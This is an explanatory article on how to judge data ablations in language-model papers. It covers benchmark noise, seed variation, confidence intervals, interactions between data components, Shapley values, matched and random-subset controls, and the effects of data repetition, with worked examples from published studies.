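# Ablation studies in applied language-model papers: how to tell whether reported gains from data components are real

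## What a data ablation is and what its numbers mean

A data ablation is an experiment that removes, adds or replaces one part of a language model's training data and compares the resulting models. Researchers use ablations to learn which parts of the data improved the model. The word "ablation" comes from medicine and biology, where it means the removal of tissue, for instance to find out what a region of the brain does. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, applied it to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

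In papers that adapt language models to a particular use, an ablation often produces two percentage scores a point or two apart, and the authors attribute the difference to the data they left out. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on how many times they trained each model, how many questions they tested it on, and what else changed along with the data.

### From training data to a table of scores

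A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, at each step computing how probable every possible next piece is. Its builders first train it on a very large body of general text. The model can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions, so they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question followed by a good answer. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that responses like those in the examples become more probable.

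The examples usually come from several sources. The Allen Institute for AI trained *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of openly released models, on a combination of real users' conversations with chatbots (a collection named WildChat), mathematics problems, examples of how to handle unsafe requests, and synthetic "persona" data, which the team generated to improve mathematics, coding and instruction following. A blend like this is a data mixture, and each separable part is a data component. Steps in preparing the data, such as a filter that removes poor examples, also count as data components.

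Researchers test the fine-tuned model on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. For example, GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Most papers report scores on several benchmarks and their average.

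An ablation table sets the scores side by side, with one row per arm, an arm being one training configuration. The full mixture has the top row, and each row below it leaves out one component. These are some of the columns in *Tulu 3* for the model with eight billion weights:

| Training data | Average of 12 scores | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 46.8 | 93.1 |
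| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.5 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 48.9 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 47.1 | 93.5 |

The effect of removing the persona data is the difference between the scores with and without it. The average fell by 1.5 points without the data. All of that came from IFEval, which fell by 19.2 points; on the other eleven scores taken together, the model did slightly better without the persona data. The team's commentary lists GSM8K among the scores that dropped, but in the table it rises from 76.2 to 76.8. A fall of 19 points is large enough to believe without a statistical test. Differences of 0.6 or 1.5 points, which are much more common in the table, are not.

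Model builders run ablations because intuition about data is unreliable. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives the example of scientific papers, which can make small models worse even though they look like ideal training text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, wants ablations to be fast, so that a team can test many ideas, and reliable, because a team with noisy scores risks "chasing noise". A team has to divide its computing time between these two aims. One fine-tuning run of the Tulu model with eight billion weights used 32 graphics processors for six hours, and one run of the 70-billion-weight version used 64 for 50 hours, so a team with five table rows to fill might train each arm only once.

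Ablations of all kinds, not only of data, are routine in machine-learning papers. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, collected 230 ablations to test whether language models can plan such experiments. They report about four per paper (mean 3.7 and median 3 in their test set), of which 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. They discarded papers without an ablation study, so the average covers only papers that have one. Reviewers also look for ablations. From 2023 to 2025, 48% of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received at least one review containing the string "ablat". Some of those mentions were praise, but in 5,960 of roughly 22,800 submissions, about a quarter, an automatic filter found a reviewer asking for a specific ablation that the paper lacked.

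### A gap of eight questions

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on a mixture that includes synthetic dialogues, which are conversations that another language model wrote. The model scores 72.0% on a benchmark of 500 questions. The team then fine-tunes the same starting model without the dialogues, and it scores 70.4%. The team does one training run for each model. The paper reports that synthetic dialogues add 1.6 points.

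A score of 72.0% is 360 right answers and 70.4% is 352, so the gap is eight questions. This is a net difference, so the full-mixture model might have got eight questions right that the other model missed and lost none, or it might have gained 40 and lost 32.

A reader could take the sentence about 1.6 points to mean any of the following:

- These two models differ on these 500 questions.
- They differ on questions of this kind, including ones that the benchmark does not contain.
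- The recipe with the dialogues gives better models on average, over many runs, than the recipe without them.
- The property that the authors name, say the back-and-forth form of the dialogues, causes the gain.

The marked answers are enough to establish the claim about these 500 questions, since 360 correct answers is more than 352. The one complication is that many models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently when it takes the test again. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model family from the Allen Institute, tested 14 models three times each. A model's scores on the science benchmark GPQA typically lay about 1.5 points from their mean, compared with 0.2 points on the broad knowledge test MMLU.

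### From these questions to questions of this kind

The standard deviation is the typical distance of single results from their mean. It also helps with the claim about questions of this kind, which treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger pool, because it helps estimate how much the gap would change with another 500.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the full-mixture model's answers have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28), or 0.45. The standard error is the typical error of the estimated score, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here it is 0.45/√500, or 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 68.1% to 75.9%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain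 the true score.

The claim, though, requires an interval for the difference. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer-science students, recommends plotting that interval whenever the claim is that one method beats another, because readers easily misjudge two separate error bars. The scores have standard errors of 2.01 and 2.04 points, so the gap has a standard error of √(2.01² + 2.04²), or about 2.9 points. Its interval runs from −4.0 to 7.2, which includes both no gain and a gain of seven points. This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both models answered the same ones. A paired comparison, which analyses the differences question by question, usually gives a narrower interval.

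Many papers report a p-value as well, or instead. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. The gap of 1.6 points is 0.56 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.58. If the two models were equally good on the wider pool, about 58% of 500-question samples would still show a gap of 1.6 points or more.

This p-value is calculated by assuming that the dialogues make no difference, so it does not mean there is a 58% probability that they are useless. A large p-value also does not show that the two models are equal. Krishnamachari describes it as only an absence of evidence against equality, and the interval here extends up to 7.2 points. With enough questions, a true difference of a tenth of a point would produce a tiny p-value, so a small p-value does not mean that the gain is large.

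### From two models to two recipes

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A training seed is the number that fixes those choices. If both runs in the example used seed 42, a second pair could use seed 123, which would give two more models and two more scores.

Suppose the team trains the full-mixture arm twice more, with new seeds, and gets 71.0% and 73.0%. The mean of the three runs is 72.0%, the standard deviation across runs is 1.0 point, and the standard error of the mean is 1.0/√3, about 0.6 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96, from 69.5% to 74.5%.

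Nobody can compute any of this with one run per arm. For the claim about the recipe, the 500 answers are 500 observations of a single run. Krishnamachari and others use the term pseudoreplication for treating such observations as independent repetitions. The tutorial's example is a researcher who simulates a million network packets in one run, then calculates a standard error as if there had been a million experiments.

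Whether uncertainty is measured across test items or across training runs can change the conclusion. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models on chrF++, a measure of how far a model's text overlaps with a reference text. A paired comparison over the test items showed a clear difference between Gemma-2-2B and the two other small models. Across training seeds, the intervals were wider and there was no clear difference in chrF++ between any of the models. The study varies the starting model rather than the data, but the calculation is the same for a data ablation. It concludes that a difference of about one point between single runs cannot be interpreted.

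The effect of the random seed depends on the model and the metric. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of teaching models to reason in Greek, scores varied more between seeds than under any change of data or recipe the team tried, but the share of the reasoning written in Greek stayed at 100% for all three seeds. Five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so a drop of 1.5 points looks real. The same drop would be within the seed variation of the 70-billion-parameter version, where three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

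Repeated runs on the same 500 questions can only show that the recipe is better on those questions. To claim that it is better on questions of this kind in general, a team has to account for the combined uncertainty from the limited number of questions and runs.

### From a better recipe to a cause

An ablation is an intervention, because the team changed the data and then measured the score. With enough runs, it can show that leaving out the dialogues lowers the score. It can't show by itself that their back-and-forth form caused the gain, because removing them also made the training set smaller, probably shortened the training, and may have removed the only examples on some topic. To test the cause, the team needs a matched control, a comparison arm that differs only in the property said to cause the gain. Here the team might rewrite each dialogue as a plain passage with the same content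 and length, and train on those passages instead.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) tested the effect of filtering by fine-tuning a model on synthetic command-line tasks. The model scored 12.4% on a benchmark of such tasks when trained on unfiltered data, 6.74% when trained only on completed attempts, and 5.06% when trained only on successful ones. Models may learn something from failed attempts, or the scores may have dropped because strict filtering discarded over half the data, which is the team's explanation. Training on a random subset of the unfiltered data, cut to the size of the filtered set, would help to tell these explanations apart.

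*Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026), which studies retraining image-and-text models after compressing their visual input, includes a control of this sort. Its ablation table pairs each row that drops a group of training data, such as charts and diagrams, with a row that drops the same number of examples at random. If scores fall equally in both rows, the amount of data explains the loss. The result is evidence for the value of charts only if the score falls further in the chart row. The random row matches the number of examples but not necessarily their length or difficulty, so differences in those could still explain the result. The team also dropped the training sources that share an origin with the benchmarks, to test whether this overlap produced the gains, and concluded that it did not.

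A matched control does not replace repeated runs. If the team with the synthetic dialogues trained its plain-passage arm once and got 71.2%, that score would differ from each of the other two by four questions and would be as noisy as they are.

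## How removing, adding and replacing a component can give different answers

The team with the synthetic dialogues measured their effect by leaving them out of the full mixture. It could also have added them to a smaller mixture, or put something simpler in their place. Krishnamachari lists these three as the basic patterns of ablation:

- **Leave-one-out** removes one component from the full mixture. The drop in score is what the component adds when everything else is already there, so it helps a team decide whether to keep the component.
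- **Add-one-in** starts from a base mixture and adds the component. The rise is what the component does for someone who has only the base.
- **Replacement** swaps the component for a simpler or more ordinary counterpart, such as plain passages for dialogues. The difference is what this particular choice adds over the obvious alternative.

The choice of design can change the measured gain severalfold. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 30,395 examples of using software tools. Its score on τ²-bench, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 52.4 to 85.1, a gain of 32.7 points. They also trained the same starting model, with the same settings, on Toucan-1.5M, a public tool-use dataset, and it scored 77.7. Replacing Toucan-1.5M with the new data therefore gained 7.4 points. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the two gains were much closer, at 35.9 and 30.3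 points, because the public data helped little there.

### Two components that overlap

Suppose a base mixture scores 60, and a team has two more components, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 66 |
| With A | 66 | 67 |

Adding A to the base raises the benchmark score by 6 points, while removing A from the full mixture, which also contains B, lowers it by 1. Both numbers are correct. Perhaps A and B are both collections of worked mathematics problems, and training on either one is enough for the model to learn most of what the benchmark requires.

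The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Here it is 67 − 66 − 66 + 60 = −5, because two separate gains of 6 would have brought the full mixture to 72 rather than 67. A negative interaction can mean that the components overlap or interfere with each other, or it can come from a ceiling on the score. A positive interaction means that the joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

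Papers often add components cumulatively, reporting results for the base, then the base with A, then the base with A and B. The gain credited to each component can then depend on the order. For example, A might appear to add 6 points and B 1 point when A is added first, but B would appear to add 6 and A 1 if B were added first. Order matters in the same way when a team settles its recipe one stage at a time.

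The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a component's gain over all possible orders in which components can be added. A gains 6 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. B's is also 3.5. The two values add up to the whole gain of 7, which makes the Shapley value suitable for dividing credit or money. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses it to share value among data suppliers, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to value whole datasets of human preferences. It is less suitable for deciding what to train on, since neither adding A to the base nor removing it from the full mixture changes the score by 3.5. The interaction is useful for showing that the team can't add up results from components it tested separately.

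The overlap in the Davinci-Tool data is larger than in this invented case. The training set has three sources, including EGTS, which consists of demonstrations in existing software systems. Training on EGTS alone raised the model's τ²-bench score by 26.5 points, but removing EGTS from the full mixture lowered the score by only 2.2. The gains from training on each source alone add up to 87.1 points. Added to the starting score of 52.4, they would give 139.5 on a scale that ends at 100. Yuan and colleagues note that their mixtures also differ in size, and EGTS supplies 45% of the examples. Removing EGTS also lowered the MCP-Atlas score by 2.2 points, which is two of the 89 tasks.

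### Why "every component contributes" does not follow

Removing both A and B would lower the score by 7 points, but a leave-one-out table would show only a 1-point drop for each. A reader of that table might expect removing both to lower the score by about 2 points. Several components can have small individual effects but a large joint effect, because when a team removes only one, the others can compensate for its absence.

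In the extreme case, the individual effects are zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small classifier trained on clusters of nearby points. Removing any single point from a cluster of two or more did not move the decision boundary, so leave-one-out gave each of those points a value of zero. Their Shapley values were positive, and smaller in larger clusters.

If every removal in a leave-one-out table lowers the score, the table shows, at most, that taking any single component out of this mixture makes it worse. It doesn't show that the full mixture is the best one. Suppose the base scores 70, adding A or B alone lowers the score to 66, and adding both gives 68. Removing both components from the full mixture then raises the score by 2 points, even though removing either one alone lowers it by 2.

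### All eight mixtures of three sources

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights on every combination of mathematics, coding and logic-puzzle data. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to practice problems. The starting model averaged 31.5 across seven benchmarks. Training on a single source raised the average to 45.1 with mathematics, 50.7 with puzzles and 35.8 with code. With two sources, it was 48.4 for mathematics and puzzles, 50.9 for puzzles and code, and 48.9 for mathematics and code. With all three, it was 56.6.

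These eight scores are enough to calculate all three measures of each source's effect, in points:

| Source | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from all three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 19.2 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Code | 4.3 | 8.2 | 4.8 |

Code is the least valuable source by the first measure and the most valuable by the second. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of four gains: 4.28 when code comes first, 3.81 after mathematics, 0.17 after puzzles, and 8.21 after both. Code comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so the first and last gains each have a weight of 1/3, and the two middle gains each have a weight of 1/6. The Shapley value is therefore 4.28/3 + (3.81 + 0.17)/6 + 8.21/3 = 4.83.

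The individual benchmark scores explain the reversal. The gain from code alone came entirely from the logic-puzzle benchmark ZebraLogicBench, where the score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. Scores on the other six benchmarks, taken together, fell slightly. Training on mathematics alone raised the ZebraLogicBench score to 18.4%, and training on puzzles alone raised it to 34.7%, so part of the gain probably comes from something the model can learn from any of the three sources, such as how to lay out an answer.

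The loss from removing code came from the coding benchmarks. Training on mathematics and puzzles without code cut the coding average from 67.5% to 44.9%. Including code brought it to about 73.6% and changed the mathematics and puzzle averages by less than 0.1 points. Most of code's benefit in the full mixture therefore came from preventing the other two sources from lowering the coding average.

The figures for mathematics are harder to interpret because adding or removing mathematics changed the settings as well as the data. Whenever a mixture included mathematics, Li and colleagues switched to the settings they used for mathematics alone, which allowed longer answers and used larger batches. Comparing the full mixture with and without code avoids this problem because both arms include mathematics.

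### Why interactions are noisier

An interaction combines four scores, each with its own noise. Suppose runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 1 point and the team trains each arm once. Counting only this training noise, the difference between two arms has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, and the interaction has a standard error of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²), or 2.0 points. To bring the interaction's standard error down to 1.4, the team would have to train each of the four arms twice. That is eight runs, compared with the two runs that give a simple difference the same precision.

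If the standard deviation is known, the interaction of −5 has a 95% interval from −8.9 to −1.1, so four single runs would be enough to detect it. They would not be enough to detect an interaction of −2, whose interval would run from −5.9 to 1.9. The Shapley value in the two-component example has a standard error of only 1.0 point, because it averages two differences from four separate runs.

Leave-one-out can't detect interactions because it never removes two components together. A factorial design can detect them by training every combination, but the number of arms doubles with each added component. Five components need 32 arms, compared with six for a leave-one-out table. If each run took 192 processor-hours, as the smaller *Tulu 3* model did, 32 arms would take about 6,100 processor-hours without repeats. Krishnamachari suggests fractional factorial designs, which train a structured subset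 of the combinations and still allow estimates of selected interactions. To estimate Shapley values, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders, trains small stand-in models and reuses the score of any combination it has already tried.

### When the amounts vary

An ablation may show that data components help each other at one dataset size and hinder each other at another. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, fine-tuned models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights on mathematics, code and general conversations, both separately and mixed, using amounts from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. With all the data, models trained on the mixture usually did worse at each ability than models trained only on the dataset for that ability. For the largest model, mixing lowered the coding score from 26.8% to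 18.9% and the mathematics score from 57.9% to 56.7%. With 1/256 of the data, models trained on the mixture generally did better than those trained on a single dataset.

The study also shows that components with different labels can contain the same kind of data. The general conversations included mathematics and code, so an arm of the original mixture labelled "without code" would still have contained code. Removing the mathematics and code cut the dataset from 86,000 conversations to 63,000, and the conflicts between abilities in the large mixtures then eased.

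Pretraining usually has a fixed budget of text, so more of one source means less of another. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, model this with a formula that the statistician Henry Scheffé published in 1958 for blends whose shares add up to one. It predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the share x of each source:

predicted loss = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

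The first sum runs over the sources and the second over pairs of different sources. If a pair's coefficient βᵢⱼ is negative, mixing the two sources gives a lower loss than their separate terms predict. This kind of formula is called a response-surface model because it describes the result as a surface over all possible mixtures.

Mao and Du fitted the model with pair terms, each a coefficient multiplied by the shares of two sources, to results from 512 very small language models. These came from an earlier project, RegMix, and were each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. Adding the pair terms as a group clearly improved the fit (F = 6.51, p < 0.001). A simplified version kept 63 of the 136 pairs, 51 of them with negative coefficients, which lower the predicted loss. The largest coefficient in magnitude, −2.62, was for web text paired with scientific papers from arXiv. This pair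 term lowers the predicted loss by about 0.66 (2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5) in a half-and-half mixture, but by only 0.03 when each source has a 10% share.

The four largest coefficients all involve web text, and Mao and Du conclude that its value comes largely from complementing other sources. Some of this apparent effect may instead come from diminishing returns on web text alone. If the first tenth of web text lowers the loss more than the last tenth, the loss plotted against the share of web text is a curve. The formula has no squared terms, and because the shares add up to one, it represents such a curve as negative pair terms between web text and every other source.

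Much of the ranking of mixtures can be predicted without interactions. For 64 mixtures used to train billion-parameter models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.88 without pair terms and 0.98 with them. Mao and Du also simulated a design concentrated on pure sources and half-and-half pairs, which matched the original design with about a quarter fewer runs. The simulation assumed the fitted surface was the true one.

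### Approximating ablations by merging models

An approach that needs less compute is to train one model on each part of the data, starting from the same weights, and then average the weights of the models whose parts belong in a mixture. The merged model approximates one trained on that mixture. *Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken and colleagues, 2025) used six fine-tuning runs of a language model with eight billion weights to approximate training on every combination of six datasets.

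*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) compared merged models with models trained on the actual mixtures, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text from outside the training sources, the perplexities of the two kinds of model had a correlation of between 0.95 and 0.99 for mixtures of two or three equal parts. The paper estimated that testing all 231 pairs of 22 academic fields would take 640 processor-hours with merging, compared with 2,688 for training a model on every pair.

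A high correlation helps in choosing between mixtures, but it does not mean that merged models reproduce the size of a gain. In *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), merged models followed the same trends as trained ones across nine ratios of mathematics to code, but their scores were offset by a consistent amount. Na and colleagues did not test whether merging can compare mixtures with different numbers of parts, which leave-one-out requires. They also measured only perplexity, on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

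Merging also omits some of the interaction between components, although a merged model's score can still reveal overlap between them. Wang and colleagues approximate the change in weights as the average of the directions in which the separate datasets push the model, plus a smaller correction. In mixed training, the correction includes each dataset's effect on how the model learns from the others. In merging, each dataset affects only its own training, because each model is trained on only one dataset. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) likewise limits the approximation to small changes in the weights. A team can use merging to shortlist mixtures, then train on the shortlisted ones to measure the differences.

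## What must stay equal between the compared runs

Removing a component also makes the training set smaller and the run shorter. If the team trains for longer to make up the difference, the model sees the remaining examples more often. The average length of answers in the data may change, and the best learning rate for the full mixture may no longer be the best one. Any of these changes could move a score by a point or two, so each could instead explain a gain credited to the component.

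### Examples, tokens and steps

Suppose the full mixture in the running example has 40,000 examples, of which 8,000 are synthetic dialogues. The dialogues average 900 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and the other examples average 300. The team trains for one epoch, which is one pass through the data, in batches of 32 examples. The weights change once per batch, and each change is a training step. Leaving out the dialogues removes 20% of the examples and steps, but 43% of the tokens. The last three rows of this table are attempts to make up the loss:

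| Arm | Different examples | Tokens processed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 40,000 | 16.8 million | 1,250 |
| No dialogues | 32,000 | 9.6 million | 1,000 |
| No dialogues, 8,000 new ordinary examples | 40,000 | 12.0 million | 1,250 |
| No dialogues, 24,000 new ordinary examples | 56,000 | 16.8 million | 1,750 |
| No dialogues, remaining data for 1.25 epochs | 32,000 | 12.0 million | 1,250 |

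If the arm with 8,000 new examples scores as well as the full mixture, the dialogues helped no more than the same number of ordinary examples would have. If only the arm with 24,000 new examples matches it, the amount of text may explain the gain, although that arm also takes more steps. The arm with 1.25 epochs tests the effect of the number of steps without adding new material.

None of the arms without dialogues matches the full mixture in all three columns. The number of tokens in one epoch equals the number of examples times their average length, so two arms can match in both tokens and examples only if their examples have the same average length. Here the dialogues are three times as long as the other examples. The team could add unusually long ordinary examples, but then it would be selecting for length. It could also fit 56,000 examples into about 1,250 steps by raising the batch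 size from 32 to 45, but then the batch size would differ.

The plain-passage control does match all three columns, but it tests only the effect of the back-and-forth form, so it can't show whether including this material improves the mixture.

The team therefore has to choose what to match based on its claim. Someone who pays writers by the example will want to match examples, and someone with a fixed computing budget will want to match tokens. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) matches tokens. It tests a method that trains on only part of each prompt and response, and compares it with a control arm that keeps the same proportion of tokens, picked at random. Some rival methods trim only the prompts or only the responses, so the study adjusts how much they cut to make the total number of tokens match as closely as possible.

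### Choosing the same amount at random

Papers on data selection often claim that a small, well-chosen subset does as well as the full data. To test whether the choice matters, a team can train another model on a random subset of the same size. This random-data control keeps the number of examples and steps equal, and uniform sampling also keeps the mix of sources roughly the same as in the full data.

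*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of reasoning in Greek, controls for the number of training examples. The team scored each reasoning example for its structure, with signs of backtracking counting for 40% of the score, signs of checking for 25%, flowing prose for 25% and length for 10%. A model trained on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples averaged 69.5. A model trained on 15,607 examples drawn at random from the same pool averaged 69.0, and one trained on all 62,562 averaged 69.5. The team had preregistered a prediction that selection would win by more than 2 points.

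The quarter of the data chosen for quality matched the whole pool at 69.5 points, but a random quarter did nearly as well, at 69.0. Without the random arm, the team could have reported only the first result. The random arm separates the effect of choosing (69.5 − 69.0 = 0.5 points) from the effect of size (69.0 − 69.5 = −0.5 points). The effect of size includes the effect of fewer training steps, since with one epoch and batches of 32, the full pool took about 1,955 steps and each subset about 488. The team had earlier found that smaller datasets seemed better, but withdrew that finding because the smaller subsets had come from different versions of the data.

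The selection did change the data, since the mean structure score was 0.836 in the chosen subset and 0.587 in the random one. But the study's heading for this result, "Data selection does nothing", is too strong for single runs. Changing only the seed moved another arm's score by 7.7 points, so a true gain of 2 points could have gone unnoticed. There may also have been little left for selection to improve, because the team had already discarded generated examples with wrong final answers.

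Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, ran the same kind of control on much larger pools. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. For the first two columns below, they chose 10,000 examples separately for each benchmark, from a pool of 200,000 in the first column and 5.8 million in the second. For the last column, they chose one set of 326,000 examples for all the benchmarks.

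| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embedding (NV) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embedding (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
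| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The perplexity methods pick examples by how badly the model predicts them. IFD picks examples where the instruction gives the model little help in predicting the answer. The embedding methods and RDS+ pick examples that resemble sample questions from the target benchmarks. RDS+ measures resemblance with the internal activations of the model the team is about to train, while the embedding methods use a separate model.

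With 326,000 examples, only RDS+ and one embedding method beat the balanced random sample. The other embedding method, NV, beat the plain random sample by 0.8 points but lost to the balanced one by 2.2, so a paper could report a gain or a loss for NV depending on its choice of baseline. The random scores are means of three runs, each with a new sample, while the other scores come from single runs. These runs are enough to believe that selecting the examples with the highest perplexity did harm, but not to rank methods that differ by half a point.

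Ivison and colleagues also counted the compute used for selection. RDS+ runs a model over the whole pool, while random sampling takes almost no compute, so with the same total compute the random arm can train on more examples. In that comparison, RDS+ did better than random sampling only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

### Why some selection methods beat random choice

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, report a much larger win over random choice. They show the model each candidate example as a demonstration and measure how much it helps with related instructions, then keep the most helpful examples and skip near-duplicates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30% of a medical question-and-answer dataset. Averaged over three medical benchmarks, the model scored 50.3% with the chosen examples, 35.8% with a random 30%, and 52.0% with the full data.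 Mistral 7B averaged 42.2% with the chosen examples, 35.4% with the random ones, and 40.8% with the full data.

Several differences between these studies could explain why their results diverge:

- **Knowledge of the test.** RDS+ had sample questions from the target benchmarks. When Ivison and colleagues gave it general chatbot conversations as samples instead, its score on the 326,000-example task fell from 50.9 to 47.8, almost level with balanced random choice. Prompts from Arena Hard, another benchmark, gave 50.4, so the samples need not come from the test itself, but they have to be well chosen.
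- **The number of examples.** Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared methods on subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, with three seeds per method and three random draws. Selection tended to beat random choice for small subsets, and the advantage shrank as the subsets grew.
- **The pool.** Nayak and colleagues also found that the best method changed when they switched to another pool. Selection has more to do in a pool full of poor or irrelevant examples than in one that a team has already cleaned.
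- **How hard the method selects.** Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, but choosing them from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.2%. With such a strict cut, any quirk of the scoring rule can dominate the subset. This may be why four of the seven methods that Ivison and colleagues tried on both pools did worse with the larger one.

Han and Huang's method compares examples only with others in the same pool, so knowledge of the test does not explain their result. The medical pool might have contained many near-duplicates, and skipping them could account for much of the gain. Comparing the method with a random subset that also skips near-duplicates would test this.

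Their random arm is also surprisingly weak. With Llama, it scored 29.5% on the medical exam benchmark MedQA, while the full data gave 44.2%. Guessing would score about 25% if each question has four options. The table doesn't give the model's score before fine-tuning, so a reader can't tell whether the chosen examples improved the model or the random ones made it worse. Nayak and colleagues criticise the field for often omitting that score, and in some of their own experiments even the strongest selection methods did not improve on the untuned model.

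Han and Huang's main comparisons are between models trained on a selected 10% of a general instruction dataset and a model trained on all of it, with no model trained on a random 10%. A score of 1 means a draw with the full-data model. On the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset with Llama, their method scored 1.215, and four rival methods scored between 1.076 and 1.198. Since all five ways of choosing the 10% beat the full set, part of the gain may come simply from training on less data, and testing a random 10% would show how much.

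### Repeating the data

If an arm makes up its missing steps with extra epochs, repetition could also explain a difference in scores, and fine-tuning studies disagree about whether repetition helps. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models on long worked reasoning for a fixed total number of steps. Scores on difficult mathematics and science questions rose when the models saw fewer examples for more epochs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead recommends adding fresh examples and keeping to about two epochs. In all 12 of its comparisons with larger datasets, training for four epochs gave a worse loss than the better of one and two. Its benchmark tests did not favour longer training either, and accuracy on IFEval fell with more epochs in about half the cases. The results may differ because the second study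 trained on tasks such as extracting information rather than long worked reasoning. It also did not hold the number of steps fixed, so its four-epoch runs trained for longer than its two-epoch runs.

An arm with repeated data will understate what the dialogues contribute if repetition helps, and overstate it if repetition hurts. The team can train both reduced arms in the table above, one with 1,000 steps and no repetition and one with 1,250 steps and some repetition. If the full mixture beats both by a similar margin, neither the missing steps nor the repetition explains the gain.

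Results from pretraining suggest that no simple correction for repetition will work. Fang et al., in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset can beat one epoch on a dataset ten times larger, provided the team adjusts the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* draws on more than 2,000 runs and concludes that a model can reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times in a mixture. The best number depends on the amount of scarce data, the computing budget and the model size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* found that repeating a medium-sized subset many times did more harm than repeating a large subset a few times or a small subset very many times.

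Repetition also distorts small trial runs, which teams use to choose a mixture before an expensive run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, with FineWeb, a much larger collection of web pages. The number of times a run repeats WikiText is

repetitions = T × h / n

where T is the number of tokens in the run, h is WikiText's share of the mixture, and n is the number of tokens in WikiText, about 117 million. In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, a 15% share means 4.8 repetitions. In a trial run of 232 million tokens, about a sixteenth as long, the same share covers only 30% of WikiText once. The trial run therefore gives no warning that a large share of WikiText will become repetitive in the full run.

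For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the best full run used 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText. The trial run pointed to training on WikiText alone, so its FineWeb share was off by 85 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues then cut each source to a sixteenth of its documents, so that n shrank along with T and the number of repetitions stayed the same. A trial run on this reduced data came within 10 points of the best share. With PubMed medical abstracts in place of WikiText, matching the repetitions cut the error from 70 points to 15.

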